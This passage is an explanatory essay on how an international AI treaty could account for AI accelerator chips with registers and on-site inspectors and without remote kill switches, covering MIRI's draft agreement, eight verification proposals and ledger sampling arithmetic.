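# Accounting for AI chips under a treaty without a remote switch

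## What it means to account for a chip

A treaty limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would need a way to check that its parties complied. Under most detailed proposals, governments would declare the specialised processors used to build large AI systems, and someone would then confirm the declaration by visiting the sites or exchanging signals with the chips. No such treaty exists. In November 2026, American and Chinese officials were preparing for talks on how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The article did not list limits on chips among the topics.

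Many states would refuse chips that a foreigner could read, locate or turn off remotely. It is an open question how well a treaty could account for chips using only an accurate list and inspectors who check it on site.

### Why count chips

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the calculations that train and run large AI models, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The common unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, which equals the capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator.

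Large training runs need thousands of accelerators because a single one would take far too long. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usually used in training. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. One H100 running at full speed would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to perform that many operations. A hundred thousand running together would need under twelve days. Real runs fall well short of full speed, so they would take perhaps two or three times longer. Leading developers work on this scale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example.

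A treaty could count programs, data or finished models instead, but all three are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes four ways in which chips differ from them. Large collections of chips are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw megawatts of power. Their owner can exclude other people from using them. Inspectors can count them and measure their speed. Very few companies can make them. Two laboratories also can't use the same chip at the same time, as they could with an algorithm.

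American export law already measures chips in this way. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a rule the US Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 requires a licence for chips bound for certain data centres abroad. The rule covers data centres that give companies headquartered in China, among other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch conversion reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

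Counting data centres would be simpler still, since buildings don't move, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise against relying on it. There are tens of thousands of data centres, few of them are likely to hold AI chips, and newer training methods may let several distant sites train a model together.

Chips are only a proxy for dangerous AI, and the proxy weakens as better algorithms reduce the number of operations that a given ability requires. The same stock of chips can do more each year, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its thresholds. The treaty would also have to specify which chips it covers. A covered chip is an AI accelerator that the treaty requires its parties to account for. Most ordinary processors and gaming cards would be excluded. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a figure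 of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, from the research group Epoch AI, which gives a sense of how many chips the parties might have to track.

### One chip from factory to destruction

The ledger records the identity, status and site of every covered chip. The host and the inspectorate both work with it. The host is the state where the chips are located, together with the operator subject to that state's law. The inspectorate checks declarations on behalf of the treaty's parties.

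Suppose an accelerator leaves a packaging plant in Taiwan in March. Its identity, the evidence that it is one particular chip, consists of a serial number on the casing and perhaps also a secret key that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon, as Nvidia does with the H100. The plant reports the serial number, and a new line in the ledger gives the chip's status, or declared condition, as "in transit". In April, technicians at a data centre in the host country mount the chip in a server with seven others. The host changes the status to "installed" and enters the data centre as the chip's site, the declared facility that houses it.

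The next year a memory fault sends the chip to a workshop, so its status changes to "under repair" and its site changes too. By the time the chip comes back, the host has agreed to idle part of its capacity, so inspectors close the rack with a tamper-evident seal, which shows visibly or electronically if anyone has opened the rack. Some years later the chip is obsolete and goes into a storeroom. Its line closes only after it has gone through a shredder while inspectors watch. One treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials have certified their destruction, because a host could otherwise write off good chips as scrap.

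The identity entry stops a host from shredding a dud in the chip's place or showing inspectors the same chip at two sites. The site entry records which building the host says houses the chip, and nobody outside the host confirms this between visits. It does not give the chip's live position, which would be more intrusive to collect.

A ledger can mislead even when every entry in it is true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the correctness of a declaration from its completeness (whether the host left anything out). Inspectors can test correctness directly at a declared site, but checking completeness depends on evidence from elsewhere, such as factory sales records, whistleblowers and national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote sensing).

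### Four powers that often travel together

Writers on the subject speak of "tracking" chips, and the word can cover four different powers.

Recording a chip in a ledger requires only that it have a mark someone can read. Reading data from the chip means taking information out of the device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty hardware-level governance measures, reports that the H100 already has internal counters for operations, memory traffic and power draw. The H100 can also produce an attestation, which is a statement of its identity and software signed with a secret key stored inside the chip.

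Location verification goes further by confirming roughly where a chip is in real time, usually by timing its replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area.

Disabling requires a remote switch, which is any means by which a party outside the site can disable or degrade a chip. The press calls it a kill switch, but it can work without anyone sending a command. In one scheme that Ansari describes, each chip runs on a licence that expires, and its performance falls to 1% of normal unless the outside party issues a new one. A remote switch may be public knowledge and written into the treaty, whereas a back door is hidden or undocumented access to a device. A host that has accepted a remote switch will worry about finding a back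 door as well.

These powers are separable, and some authors keep them separate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats an audited registry, remote location checks and remote enforcement as distinct features. Others combine them, as when *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that new chips should have to "securely attest to their location in order to function", so that a chip would stop working if it could not prove its location. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include kill switches. Two more rely on expiring licences, which have much the same effect. The remaining two include a registry but neither kill switches nor expiring licences.

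The term "hardware-enabled" is also ambiguous. O'Gara and colleagues use it for functions built into the hardware that either let outsiders see how developers use their chips or enforce rules on them. Ansari's list of "hardware-level" measures is broader, ranging from chip registries and visits by inspectors to remote disablement. A government that agreed to "hardware-enabled verification" could be accepting either a check of serial numbers or another country's power to disable its chips. The measures also differ in readiness. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now and a chip registry as a near-term prospect, but says remote disablement still needs research and is politically speculative because of objections about sovereignty.

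### The design rule and its two readings

A ledger without a remote switch is based on the rule that no outside party may read, locate or disable a covered chip from a distance, though inspectors may examine it at its site with the host present.

"Outside party" has to include the chip's manufacturer as well as foreign governments and the inspectorate. Chips with secure start-up run only approved system software, and Baker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor typically approves it. A rule that bound only governments would still let the manufacturer control chips through the software it approves.

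The rule does not restrict the host's own controls. A host can still cut the power to a hall of accelerators while inspectors watch. The rule also allows satellite photographs of the building. Cameras inside the building are a harder case. Scher and Thiergart include them in their low-technology approach, alongside a registry and inspectors who count chips. A camera that sends live pictures abroad comes close to locating the chips from a distance, unlike one that stores its pictures until the next visit.

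The rule can be read strictly or loosely on electronic evidence. On the strict reading, the inspectorate may not read a chip electronically, even at the site, and must rely on visual inspection, labels and seals. On the loose reading, inspectors may connect a device to the chip while the host watches, and between visits the host may collect signed statements from its own chips and send them out.

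| Act | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector reads the printed serial number or checks a seal by eye | Yes | Yes |
| Inspector connects a reading device to the chip at its site, host present | No | Yes |
| Host sends the inspectorate a statement signed by the chip | No | Yes |
| Outside server queries the chip directly | No | No |
| Outside party times the chip's replies to find it | No | No |
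| Outside party can withhold a licence that the chip needs to run | No | No |

The loose reading provides stronger evidence of identity, since a label is easier to forge than a signature. But the treaty would have to fix when signed statements are sent and what they contain. If the inspectorate could demand one at any moment and time the answer, the statements would become a way to verify location.

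### A host that cheats, a verifier that spies

The inspectorate fears that the host will cheat. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that possesses the chips and is willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Such a state could keep chips off the ledger, move listed ones between visits, or extract a chip's secret key and use it to make another device pass as that chip. The risk from a gap between visits depends on breakout time, the time a violator needs from the first breach to complete a prohibited activity. With 100,000 H100s, the run of 10^26 operations described above takes weeks. An annual visit would come too late to stop it, though a broken seal might reveal it afterwards.

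Ansari argues that the sensible standard against a state is tamper-evident hardware, because nobody should expect hardware to be tamper-proof. A state laboratory can open and alter a single chip, but altering thousands is economically implausible, and inspectors need only find the traces. This argument suits a ledger fairly well, but it helps less against a host that moves intact chips to another building.

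The host has the opposite fear, that the verifier will spy or coerce. Its machines hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code and users' data. Baker and colleagues point out that verification in past arms control had to avoid leaks with serious security consequences to be politically acceptable. Two tools address the risk of leaks. Managed access is a set of inspection rules that let the host protect secrets while inspectors check a specific claim. For example, the host can cover screens while inspectors count serial numbers. A cryptographic commitment is a short code that fixes the content of a declaration without revealing it, so the host can commit to its whole list now and reveal individual entries for checking later.

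Neither tool helps against coercion. Whoever holds a remote switch can threaten to use it in a dispute unrelated to AI, and Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for an AI inspectorate, works by consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Less powerful controls than a remote switch already arouse suspicion. Lee, Amin and Lun report in *U.S. explores location trackers for AI chips, official says* that Beijing summoned Nvidia over American plans for location tracking and other alleged risks. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

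Measures that reassure one side tend to alarm the other. Baker and colleagues accept some tools that both verify and enforce, but they urge caution and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The design rule is stricter: it gives outsiders no control over the chip and relies on visiting inspectors instead.

### Where chips are and what they compute

A ledger shows where chips are, but not what they compute. While nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that permitted and prohibited computations at an AI data centre leave no physical traces that would tell them apart. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so serial numbers can't confirm an operator's claim that he is only answering customers' queries. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Scher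 and Thiergart's work there, uses much the same example.

Baker and colleagues ask for two declarations: which large clusters an organisation owns, and what it does with them. The second is far more sensitive and far harder to check. Checking it calls for methods such as logging chip activity, rerunning declared work on a machine that both sides trust, or measuring power and network traffic.

What it takes to account for a chip depends on what the treaty forbids. A cap on the number of chips, or a duty to keep them all at declared sites, needs only a correct and complete ledger. A duty to keep chips switched off also needs seals or power measurements that cover the time between visits. A treaty that lets chips run but bans certain kinds of training needs a declaration of what the chips are used for and some way to test it, because a host could pass every inspection of its ledger, with each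 chip in its declared rack, while using them to train a forbidden model.

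## What treaty drafts would count and control

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one of the most detailed treaty drafts on AI chips, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI expects that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. The draft therefore bans any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the level at which the revoked American order required only a report. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could go ahead if American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre approved them in writing.

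Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would serve as the inspectorate, receiving declarations and organising checks. The drafters admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and they call their numbers guesses. They still had to settle practical details that a general proposal can leave open, such as what a chip register contains and how often a government updates it.

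### The threshold of 16 chips

Article II covers AI chips only when they are part of a cluster. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips, in one place or working together over a network, with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would count. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory has.

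The number is based on how long sixteen H100s would take to reach the treaty's computing limits. At half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would need a week to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the banned 10^24. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore exceed the lower limit without being detected, but the cluster would be poorly suited to exceeding the upper one.

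A state could try to combine small clusters. A hundred rooms with 16 H100s each would reach 10^24 operations in about a week if they could work as one machine. Article II treats chips networked to work together as one cluster, however far apart they are, and Article VIII restricts research into training methods that would spread the work over unmonitored sites. Inspectors couldn't enforce either rule by counting chips, because each room would look harmless on its own.

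Because the draft agreement covers clusters, whether a chip must be declared depends on how many others are with it. Twelve H100s in an office fall outside the agreement, but if someone brings in five more, the owner has to declare all 17. New chips are less of a problem because Article VI has the inspectorate track them from the factory until someone installs them in a declared cluster. For older chips, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. The drafters considered requiring registration of every chip and every sale, but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain once owners have declared their clusters. A ledger of individual accelerators would be longer, but a host could not remove a chip from it by moving the chip away from the others.

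The threshold would soon be too high if algorithms kept improving. The drafters cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. To give the same assurance, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. The ledger would then have to include hardware that hobbyists own. This is one of the drafters' main reasons for restricting research as well as hardware.

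### The register and the factories

Under Article V, each government would have to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and send the inspectorate a register within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers or other identifiers "where available". Governments would have to update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for the inspectorate's approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

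The register records identity and site but not status. An inspector who found an empty slot would have to work out from transfer notices and destruction certificates whether the chip was in a workshop or missing. The words "where available" are also a weakness, because inspectors could check only the quantity of chips without readable serial numbers, and a host could show them the same chips at two sites.

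The draft agreement's timetable is inconsistent. Article V allows 120 days for all covered clusters, but an appendix sets a slower schedule. Authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Tracking down clusters of between 16 and 100 would take up to two years. The appendix's schedule is more believable. Under Article V, a government that could not find its smaller clusters would be in breach after four months, and it would be hard to distinguish from one that was hiding them.

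Consolidating chips at fewer sites would make them easier to inspect. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, with monitoring added. Chips in clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to shared facilities, and their owners would use them over a network, as cloud customers do. The drafters suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

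The drafters consider consolidation necessary with present technology. Chips now in use are not secure enough to govern reliably from a distance, and the drafters rely on an outside estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret. After that, they think, remote monitoring might make consolidation unnecessary. A treaty that ruled out remote access would not have that option. It would need declared sites and travelling inspectors for as long as it lasted, and its negotiators would have to budget for that.

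Article VI extends the record back to the factory. The inspectorate would monitor production of the logic chips and the high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the processor), followed by testing, packaging and assembly. Plants that it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales between parties would normally be allowed and the inspectorate would record them, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production to keep any party from stockpiling chips before leaving the treaty.

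Much of this depends on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and could not easily sign a treaty with Beijing. The drafters suggest covering its chip plants with an arrangement like the one for its nuclear facilities. Taiwan is outside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons but considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

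### The clause that adds a switch

Beyond the register, Article VII would require governments to accept "continuous on-site verification" of chip use at declared clusters, by methods the inspectorate chooses. The possible methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, declarations of the work done, and reruns of that work to check the declarations. They also include mechanisms on the chip itself, among them one that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely when nobody can verify that a party is complying.

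That last item is a remote switch, though it is optional because the article lists what the methods "may include". It also fits badly with the rest of the draft agreement. In their notes on withdrawal, the drafters describe "mutual killswitches" and chips that need licences from several countries as options that other negotiators might add, and say they kept their own text to minimal methods of deterrence. The draft takes its argument from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose website has another, undated version of the article. That version, *Article VII*, has nearly the same list of methods but does not mention remote deactivation. It looks as if negotiators could delete the switch without rewriting anything around it.

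The article already has a fallback that works without a remote switch. If the inspectorate cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the operator must power them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off. The drafters rely on this because they expect that owners could bypass today's remote monitoring.

The clause would affect countries unequally. The Executive Council acts by consensus, so while the United States and China were its only members, neither could lawfully switch off the other's chips. Together they could switch off the chips in any other country that accepted the clause, and that country would have no vote. The draft doesn't specify who would hold the keys, and the consensus rule would offer little protection if one government or manufacturer could send the command alone.

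The table sorts the draft's main powers by the two interpretations of the design rule. The strict interpretation limits inspectors to visual inspection, labels and seals, while the loose one also lets them take electronic readings at the site.

| Power in the MIRI draft | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Register of serial numbers and sites | Yes | Yes |
| Notice and approval of transfers, witnessed destruction | Yes | Yes |
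| Inspectors at chip factories | Yes | Yes |
| Inspectors living at or visiting data centres | Yes | Yes |
| Meters for power, heat and network traffic | No | Yes, if inspectors read them at the site |
| On-chip records of use | No | Yes, if inspectors read them at the site or the host sends them |
| Location tracking through chip software | No | No |
| Remote deactivation by the Executive Council | No | No |

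The location tracking in the table comes from the appendix, which would require it for any chip that receives performance or security updates. Removing it would not weaken the treaty much. The drafters rate it as only somewhat useful for small clusters and do not rate it for large ones. An owner can decline the update, and the drafters doubt that current chips could withstand a state's attempts to defeat the tracking.

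Limits on how fast chips may run could be allowed or forbidden under the rule, depending on how they are imposed. The draft agreement would let the inspectorate restrict the bandwidth between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. A slow cable can impose this limit, and an inspector can examine the cable. The rule would forbid a software limit that outsiders can change from abroad, because it would let them degrade the chip remotely.

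The rule would cause the most difficulty at sensitive sites. Intelligence agencies and armed forces have large computing centres of their own, and Article VII lets them give foreign inspectors less physical access in exchange for more automated monitoring. The strict reading rules out most of that monitoring. A defence ministry would then have to admit more foreign inspectors to its most secret computer halls or ask for an exemption, and an exempt hall would be an obvious place to hide a training run.

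Relying on inspectors also makes the inspection rules more important. Under Article X, a party that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call, and each party would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. The two countries that matter most could therefore avoid the main check on undeclared sites, although each could still use satellites and spies to monitor the other.

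Under Article IV, the inspectorate would keep the power to order a developer to pause a training run that looks dangerous, and the host would carry out the order by its own means. Article XII is harder to reconcile with a rule against outside control because it permits other parties, as a last resort, to sabotage a violator's AI development by cyberattack or destroy its hardware by military force. Without a remote switch, other parties could still disable a host's chips, but they would have to risk an attack instead of sending a command.

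### Eight proposals compared

Negotiators who wanted a chip register without a remote switch would find few existing proposals to copy. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into categories and put a dot in a table wherever a proposal had at least one measure in a category. The eight are MIRI's draft, Scher and Thiergart's catalogue of mechanisms, Baker and colleagues' study, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), and proposals by Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Wasil and colleagues (2024).

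The table below copies five of their categories. Offline licences are the expiring kind that an outside party has to renew.

| Proposal | Chip location registry | On-site inspectors | On-chip verification | Kill switch | Offline licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MIRI draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Miotti and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
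| Aguirre | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wasil and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Harack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Scher and Thiergart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the proposals compared here, only those by Wasil and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues include a registry but neither a kill switch nor an offline licence. MIRI's draft includes a registry in Article V and a kill switch in Article VII.

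People who have thought hard about verification have proposed keeping a record of chips without the power to disable them. This shows that a record doesn't require that power, but it doesn't show much more. An empty cell may mean that the writers rejected a kill switch or only that they didn't discuss it. Baker and colleagues are cautious about enforcement tools but don't rule them out. "Chip location registry" could also mean either a written list of declared sites or a system in which chips report their own position, and the design rule forbids the second. Anyone using either proposal as a precedent would first have to find out which kind of registry it has.

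The eight proposals are also not independent of one another. Scher helped write three of them, and Brundage, a co-author of Baker and colleagues' study, also worked on Harack and colleagues' report. Koopmanschap is himself a co-author of the Al Ramiah proposal. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry, which may reflect a small group of researchers reading each other's work and writing together as much as separate judgements that a registry is needed.

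The comparison also can't show that a registry without a switch would be enforceable. Koopmanschap and Barten do argue that a control regime like MIRI's would be technically sufficient for the chips inside it. In the worst case, where monitoring can't establish what a data centre is doing, they say that shutting down the whole facility would still be reliable, because the chips are in one place and the operator can cut power to all of them from a single point.

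This argument supports doing without a remote switch, but it assumes that the operator, or someone else on site, is willing to cut the power. That is a fair assumption when a company defies its own government, because the police can enter the site. When the government is breaking the treaty, the inspectors can only report what they have seen and hope that other governments act in time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not test this case because they analyze only technical feasibility and leave aside law, commerce and sovereignty. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the control of declared ones does.

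### Two catalogues of parts

Baker and colleagues' study and Scher and Thiergart's catalogue are closer to collections of tools for building a registry than to draft treaties. Baker and colleagues drew on existing literature and 18 interviews to describe six "layers" of verification, all of which a cheater would have to evade. Some are security features inside the chip or monitoring devices attached to it, and others depend on people, such as whistleblowers.

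Under the strict reading of the design rule, a ledger without remote access loses the features inside the chip and the attached devices, which leaves only the checks that depend on people. The loose reading keeps more of the electronic layers, provided that inspectors collect the results at the site or the host sends them. A layered design gets its safety from having several ways to catch the same violation, so a treaty that adopts the strict reading would probably need more inspectors and better protection for whistleblowers than Baker and colleagues' full design would.

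Scher and Thiergart's catalogue is broader still. Koopmanschap and Barten counted up to a hundred separate measures in it, which they merged into wider categories, covering 24 of the 34 they used. It includes both kill switches and the low-technology registry with inspectors who count chips. This breadth makes it a poor guide to what Scher and Thiergart would want in any one treaty, but a useful source of designs. A negotiator could take the registry, the factory inspections and the use of financial records to trace purchases, and leave out the kill switches.

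### Where official talks stood

Governments were working on much smaller steps in November 2026. According to VOA, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen that month, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, had discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other's countries of serious AI incidents. The mechanism was not yet operating, and the two countries still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

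Days before the summit, the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, also signed a declaration on securing the chip supply chain. It included a promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Customs services that pursue smuggled chips would collect some of the records that a ledger needs. But China did not sign, and its foreign ministry responded that it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in the field. It would be hard to build a ledger that both sides trust from records that one side gathered to keep chips from the other.

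The proposed path from talks of this kind to a treaty has three stages before the full agreement. In the first, the United States and China would make a joint declaration on responsible AI, start tracking chips at home and publish limited figures. In the second, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying chip use. The incident mechanism belongs with the secure channels of the second stage. The yearly reports, the nearest thing to a ledger before the treaty itself, would include the locations and capacities of data centres but would not identify individual chips.

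## Keeping and checking the ledger

To check those yearly reports chip by chip, the parties would need a ledger entry for every accelerator, rules about who may change an entry, and a way to test thousands of entries by inspecting a few hundred chips. None of this requires a signal from the chips. A clerk could keep the ledger in a spreadsheet, and an inspector could check it in person against the serial numbers on the chips.

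Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested a directory of chip owners. Governments would monitor the few plants that can make advanced chips, so they would know how many chips exist. Each company that handled the chips would be responsible for them until it passed them on, and the directory would link each chip's number to its final owner. Owners would report later sales and breakages, and inspectors would test the directory by asking to see randomly chosen chips. Shavit wanted the directory for a larger scheme, in which inspectors read records of training from the chips, and wrote little about its upkeep, leaving open who may change an entry and what proof is needed to close one. Shavit conceded that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might be unable to locate.

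*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which predates the joint study by Baker and colleagues, concentrates on inspections. Its annex on "AI chip accounts" would require states to report the existence, location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. Data-centre-quality chips would be allowed only in production plants, data centres, storage or destruction facilities, or in transit between these for a limited time. Baker offers the annex to show that such accounts are possible, not as a recommendation. It leaves open which chips to cover and how to let private individuals own ordinary ones without creating a loophole. It also omits repair workshops from the permitted locations, although a large operator will nearly always have a few chips under repair.

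A later proposal, for a public register kept by an international non-profit, covers sales in more detail. Buyer and seller would both confirm a transfer within about seven days. Chip makers would pay a refundable deposit of perhaps 5% of the price, and later owners would collect it in instalments over five years as long as their records were accurate. Deposits and fines would put pressure on companies but do little against a government that was hiding chips itself, and the proposal has no inspection scheme designed for that case.

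### One line of the ledger

Together, the three proposals suggest a ledger entry roughly like the one below, which also includes a few fields needed for the arithmetic. The examples are invented.

| Field | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number and model | Chip plant |
| Capacity | 1 H100-equivalent | Chip plant |
| Owner and operator | The company that owns the chip and the one that runs it | Host |
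| Site | A declared data centre | Host |
| Server | The number of the server that contains the chip | Host |
| Status | Installed | Host, in some cases with an inspector |
| Dates | Change on 9 March, report on 11 March | Whoever signs |
| Signatures | Sender and receiver | Both |
| Last check | Date of the last inspection, and the seal number if there is one | Inspectorate |

The entry has two dates because a late report and a false one can look the same on the day of an inspection. Inspectors need the server number to find the chip in a hall with thousands of others. Nobody should be able to overwrite an old line. If a clerk types the wrong serial number, the correction should be a new line with its own date and signature, so that inspectors can still see the original.

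The non-profit proposal would also record who rents each chip. Renting out a chip doesn't move it or change its condition, so rentals belong with the declarations of use and can be left out of a ledger of identity, status and site.

### Who signs each change

| Change of status | Who signs |
|---|---|
| New entry, in transit | Chip plant, with an inspector there |
| In transit to stored, installed or under repair | Receiver, matched with the sender's notice |
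| Stored to installed, or back, at one site | Operator |
| Installed or stored to under repair, or back, at one site | Operator |
| Stored, installed or under repair to in transit | Sender, who names the receiver |
| Installed or stored to sealed, or back | Operator and inspector |
| Stored or under repair to destroyed | Operator and inspector |

The table deliberately leaves out some status changes. A chip can't go straight from "in transit" to "destroyed", so a host that says a truck burned has to deliver the wreckage to a site and let an inspector examine it. A destroyed chip can't change status again. The table has no "lost" status, because a host could use it to clear missing chips from its books. A chip that the host can't find keeps its last status and stays in the stock total, where it shows up as a gap until the inspectorate closes the case. Shavit proposes an investigation if a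 large number of one owner's chips disappear or come back damaged beyond recognition. A treaty would need a rule for small losses too, since a host could otherwise lose a few chips every month without triggering an investigation.

Both the sender and the recipient need to report each transfer. Suppose site A says it has sent 300 chips to site B. If only A reported, it could sell the chips secretly and remove them from its books. If only B reported, it could acknowledge 260, hide 40 and leave A to explain the difference. With both reports, the ledger shows 300 leaving, 260 arriving and 40 in transit. When the time limit for transit runs out, inspectors know which two sites to visit and which week to ask about. Under Shavit's rule, the most recent holder would be responsible for the missing 40.

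An auditor could also match declared shipments with the carrier's tracking data and air waybills or bills of lading, and with the receiving warehouse's reports, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They warn that people can forge documents, and think that paper checks alone would work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication.

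Having both the sender and the receiver report a chip transfer works best when they have opposing interests, as when a chip crosses the border between rival states. A government that controls both parties can dictate both reports. Within a single country, double reporting therefore mostly catches theft and bad bookkeeping by companies, and inspectors have to look at the chips themselves to catch cheating by the state.

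### The balance at one site

Between two inspections, the ledger for a site should obey a simple equation:

opening stock + arrivals − departures − destroyed = book stock

Take a data centre that starts the year with 19,150 covered chips. It receives 1,200 from the factory, sends 300 to other sites, and shreds 50 in front of an inspector:

19,150 + 1,200 − 300 − 50 = 20,000

Inspectors then count the chips in the building and compare the result with 20,000. Changes between "stored", "installed" and "sealed" don't affect the total, and neither do repairs on the premises. A chip sent to an outside workshop counts as a departure, and as an arrival when it returns.

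The opening figure is the hardest to get. It has to come from a full count, because any error in it will carry into every later balance. Scher and Thiergart describe the general method as locating chips at one point in time and then keeping them under observation. Existing trade records are a poor substitute for a count. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, has records of cumulative shipments but not of what is at a site now. The bureau's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although data centres abroad with a special authorisation must keep them and report twice a year.

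Now suppose the inspectors count 19,980 chips, 20 fewer than the ledger lists. At a uranium plant, a difference of one part in a thousand might be measurement error, because much of the material is powder or liquid and the accounts depend on weighing, sampling and chemical analysis. The statistical volume of the IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) separates such errors from mistakes, where someone records a value other than the one measured. Counting chips can produce mistakes but not measurement errors, so a shortfall of 20 means that someone miscounted, someone failed to record a change, or 20 chips are somewhere else. A second count can rule out a miscount, and inspectors can read the serial numbers to find out which 20 chips to ask about.

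A matching total is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a host could replace 200 accelerators with dummies or older models and the count would still be 20,000. Inspectors therefore have to check the chips' identities as well as their number, and under Baker's annex they do this in two ways. They pick serial numbers from the ledger and ask the operator to produce those chips, which exposes missing ones. They also pick chips in the server room and look them up in the ledger, which exposes chips the host never listed.

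### How many chips to check

Reading all 20,000 serial numbers would take a long time and interrupt the site's work, so inspectors would check a sample. Suppose the ledger lists N chips, D of them are missing or false, and inspectors draw n lines at random. The host gets away with it only if all D bad lines fall outside the sample. For any one of them, the chance of that is (N − n)/N, or 1 − n/N. If that line has escaped, N − 1 lines remain, of which n are in the sample, so the next bad line escapes with a chance of 1 − n/(N − 1). Continuing through all D lines gives the exact chance of missing everything:

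(1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − D + 1))

The denominators run from N down to N − D + 1. They are close together when D is much smaller than N, so replacing each of them with their average, N − (D − 1)/2, changes little. The product then becomes a single term raised to the power D. Setting it equal to β, the accepted chance of missing all the bad lines, and solving for n gives the sampling rule:

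n ≈ (N − (D − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/D))

The same formula appears in the IAEA manual, next to a simpler version, N × (1 − β^(1/D)), that asks for slightly too many checks. For 95% detection, β is 0.05. At the site with 20,000 chips, the rule gives these results, with fractions rounded up:

| Missing or false chips (D) | N − (D − 1)/2 | 1 − 0.05^(1/D) | Checks needed | Share of the site |
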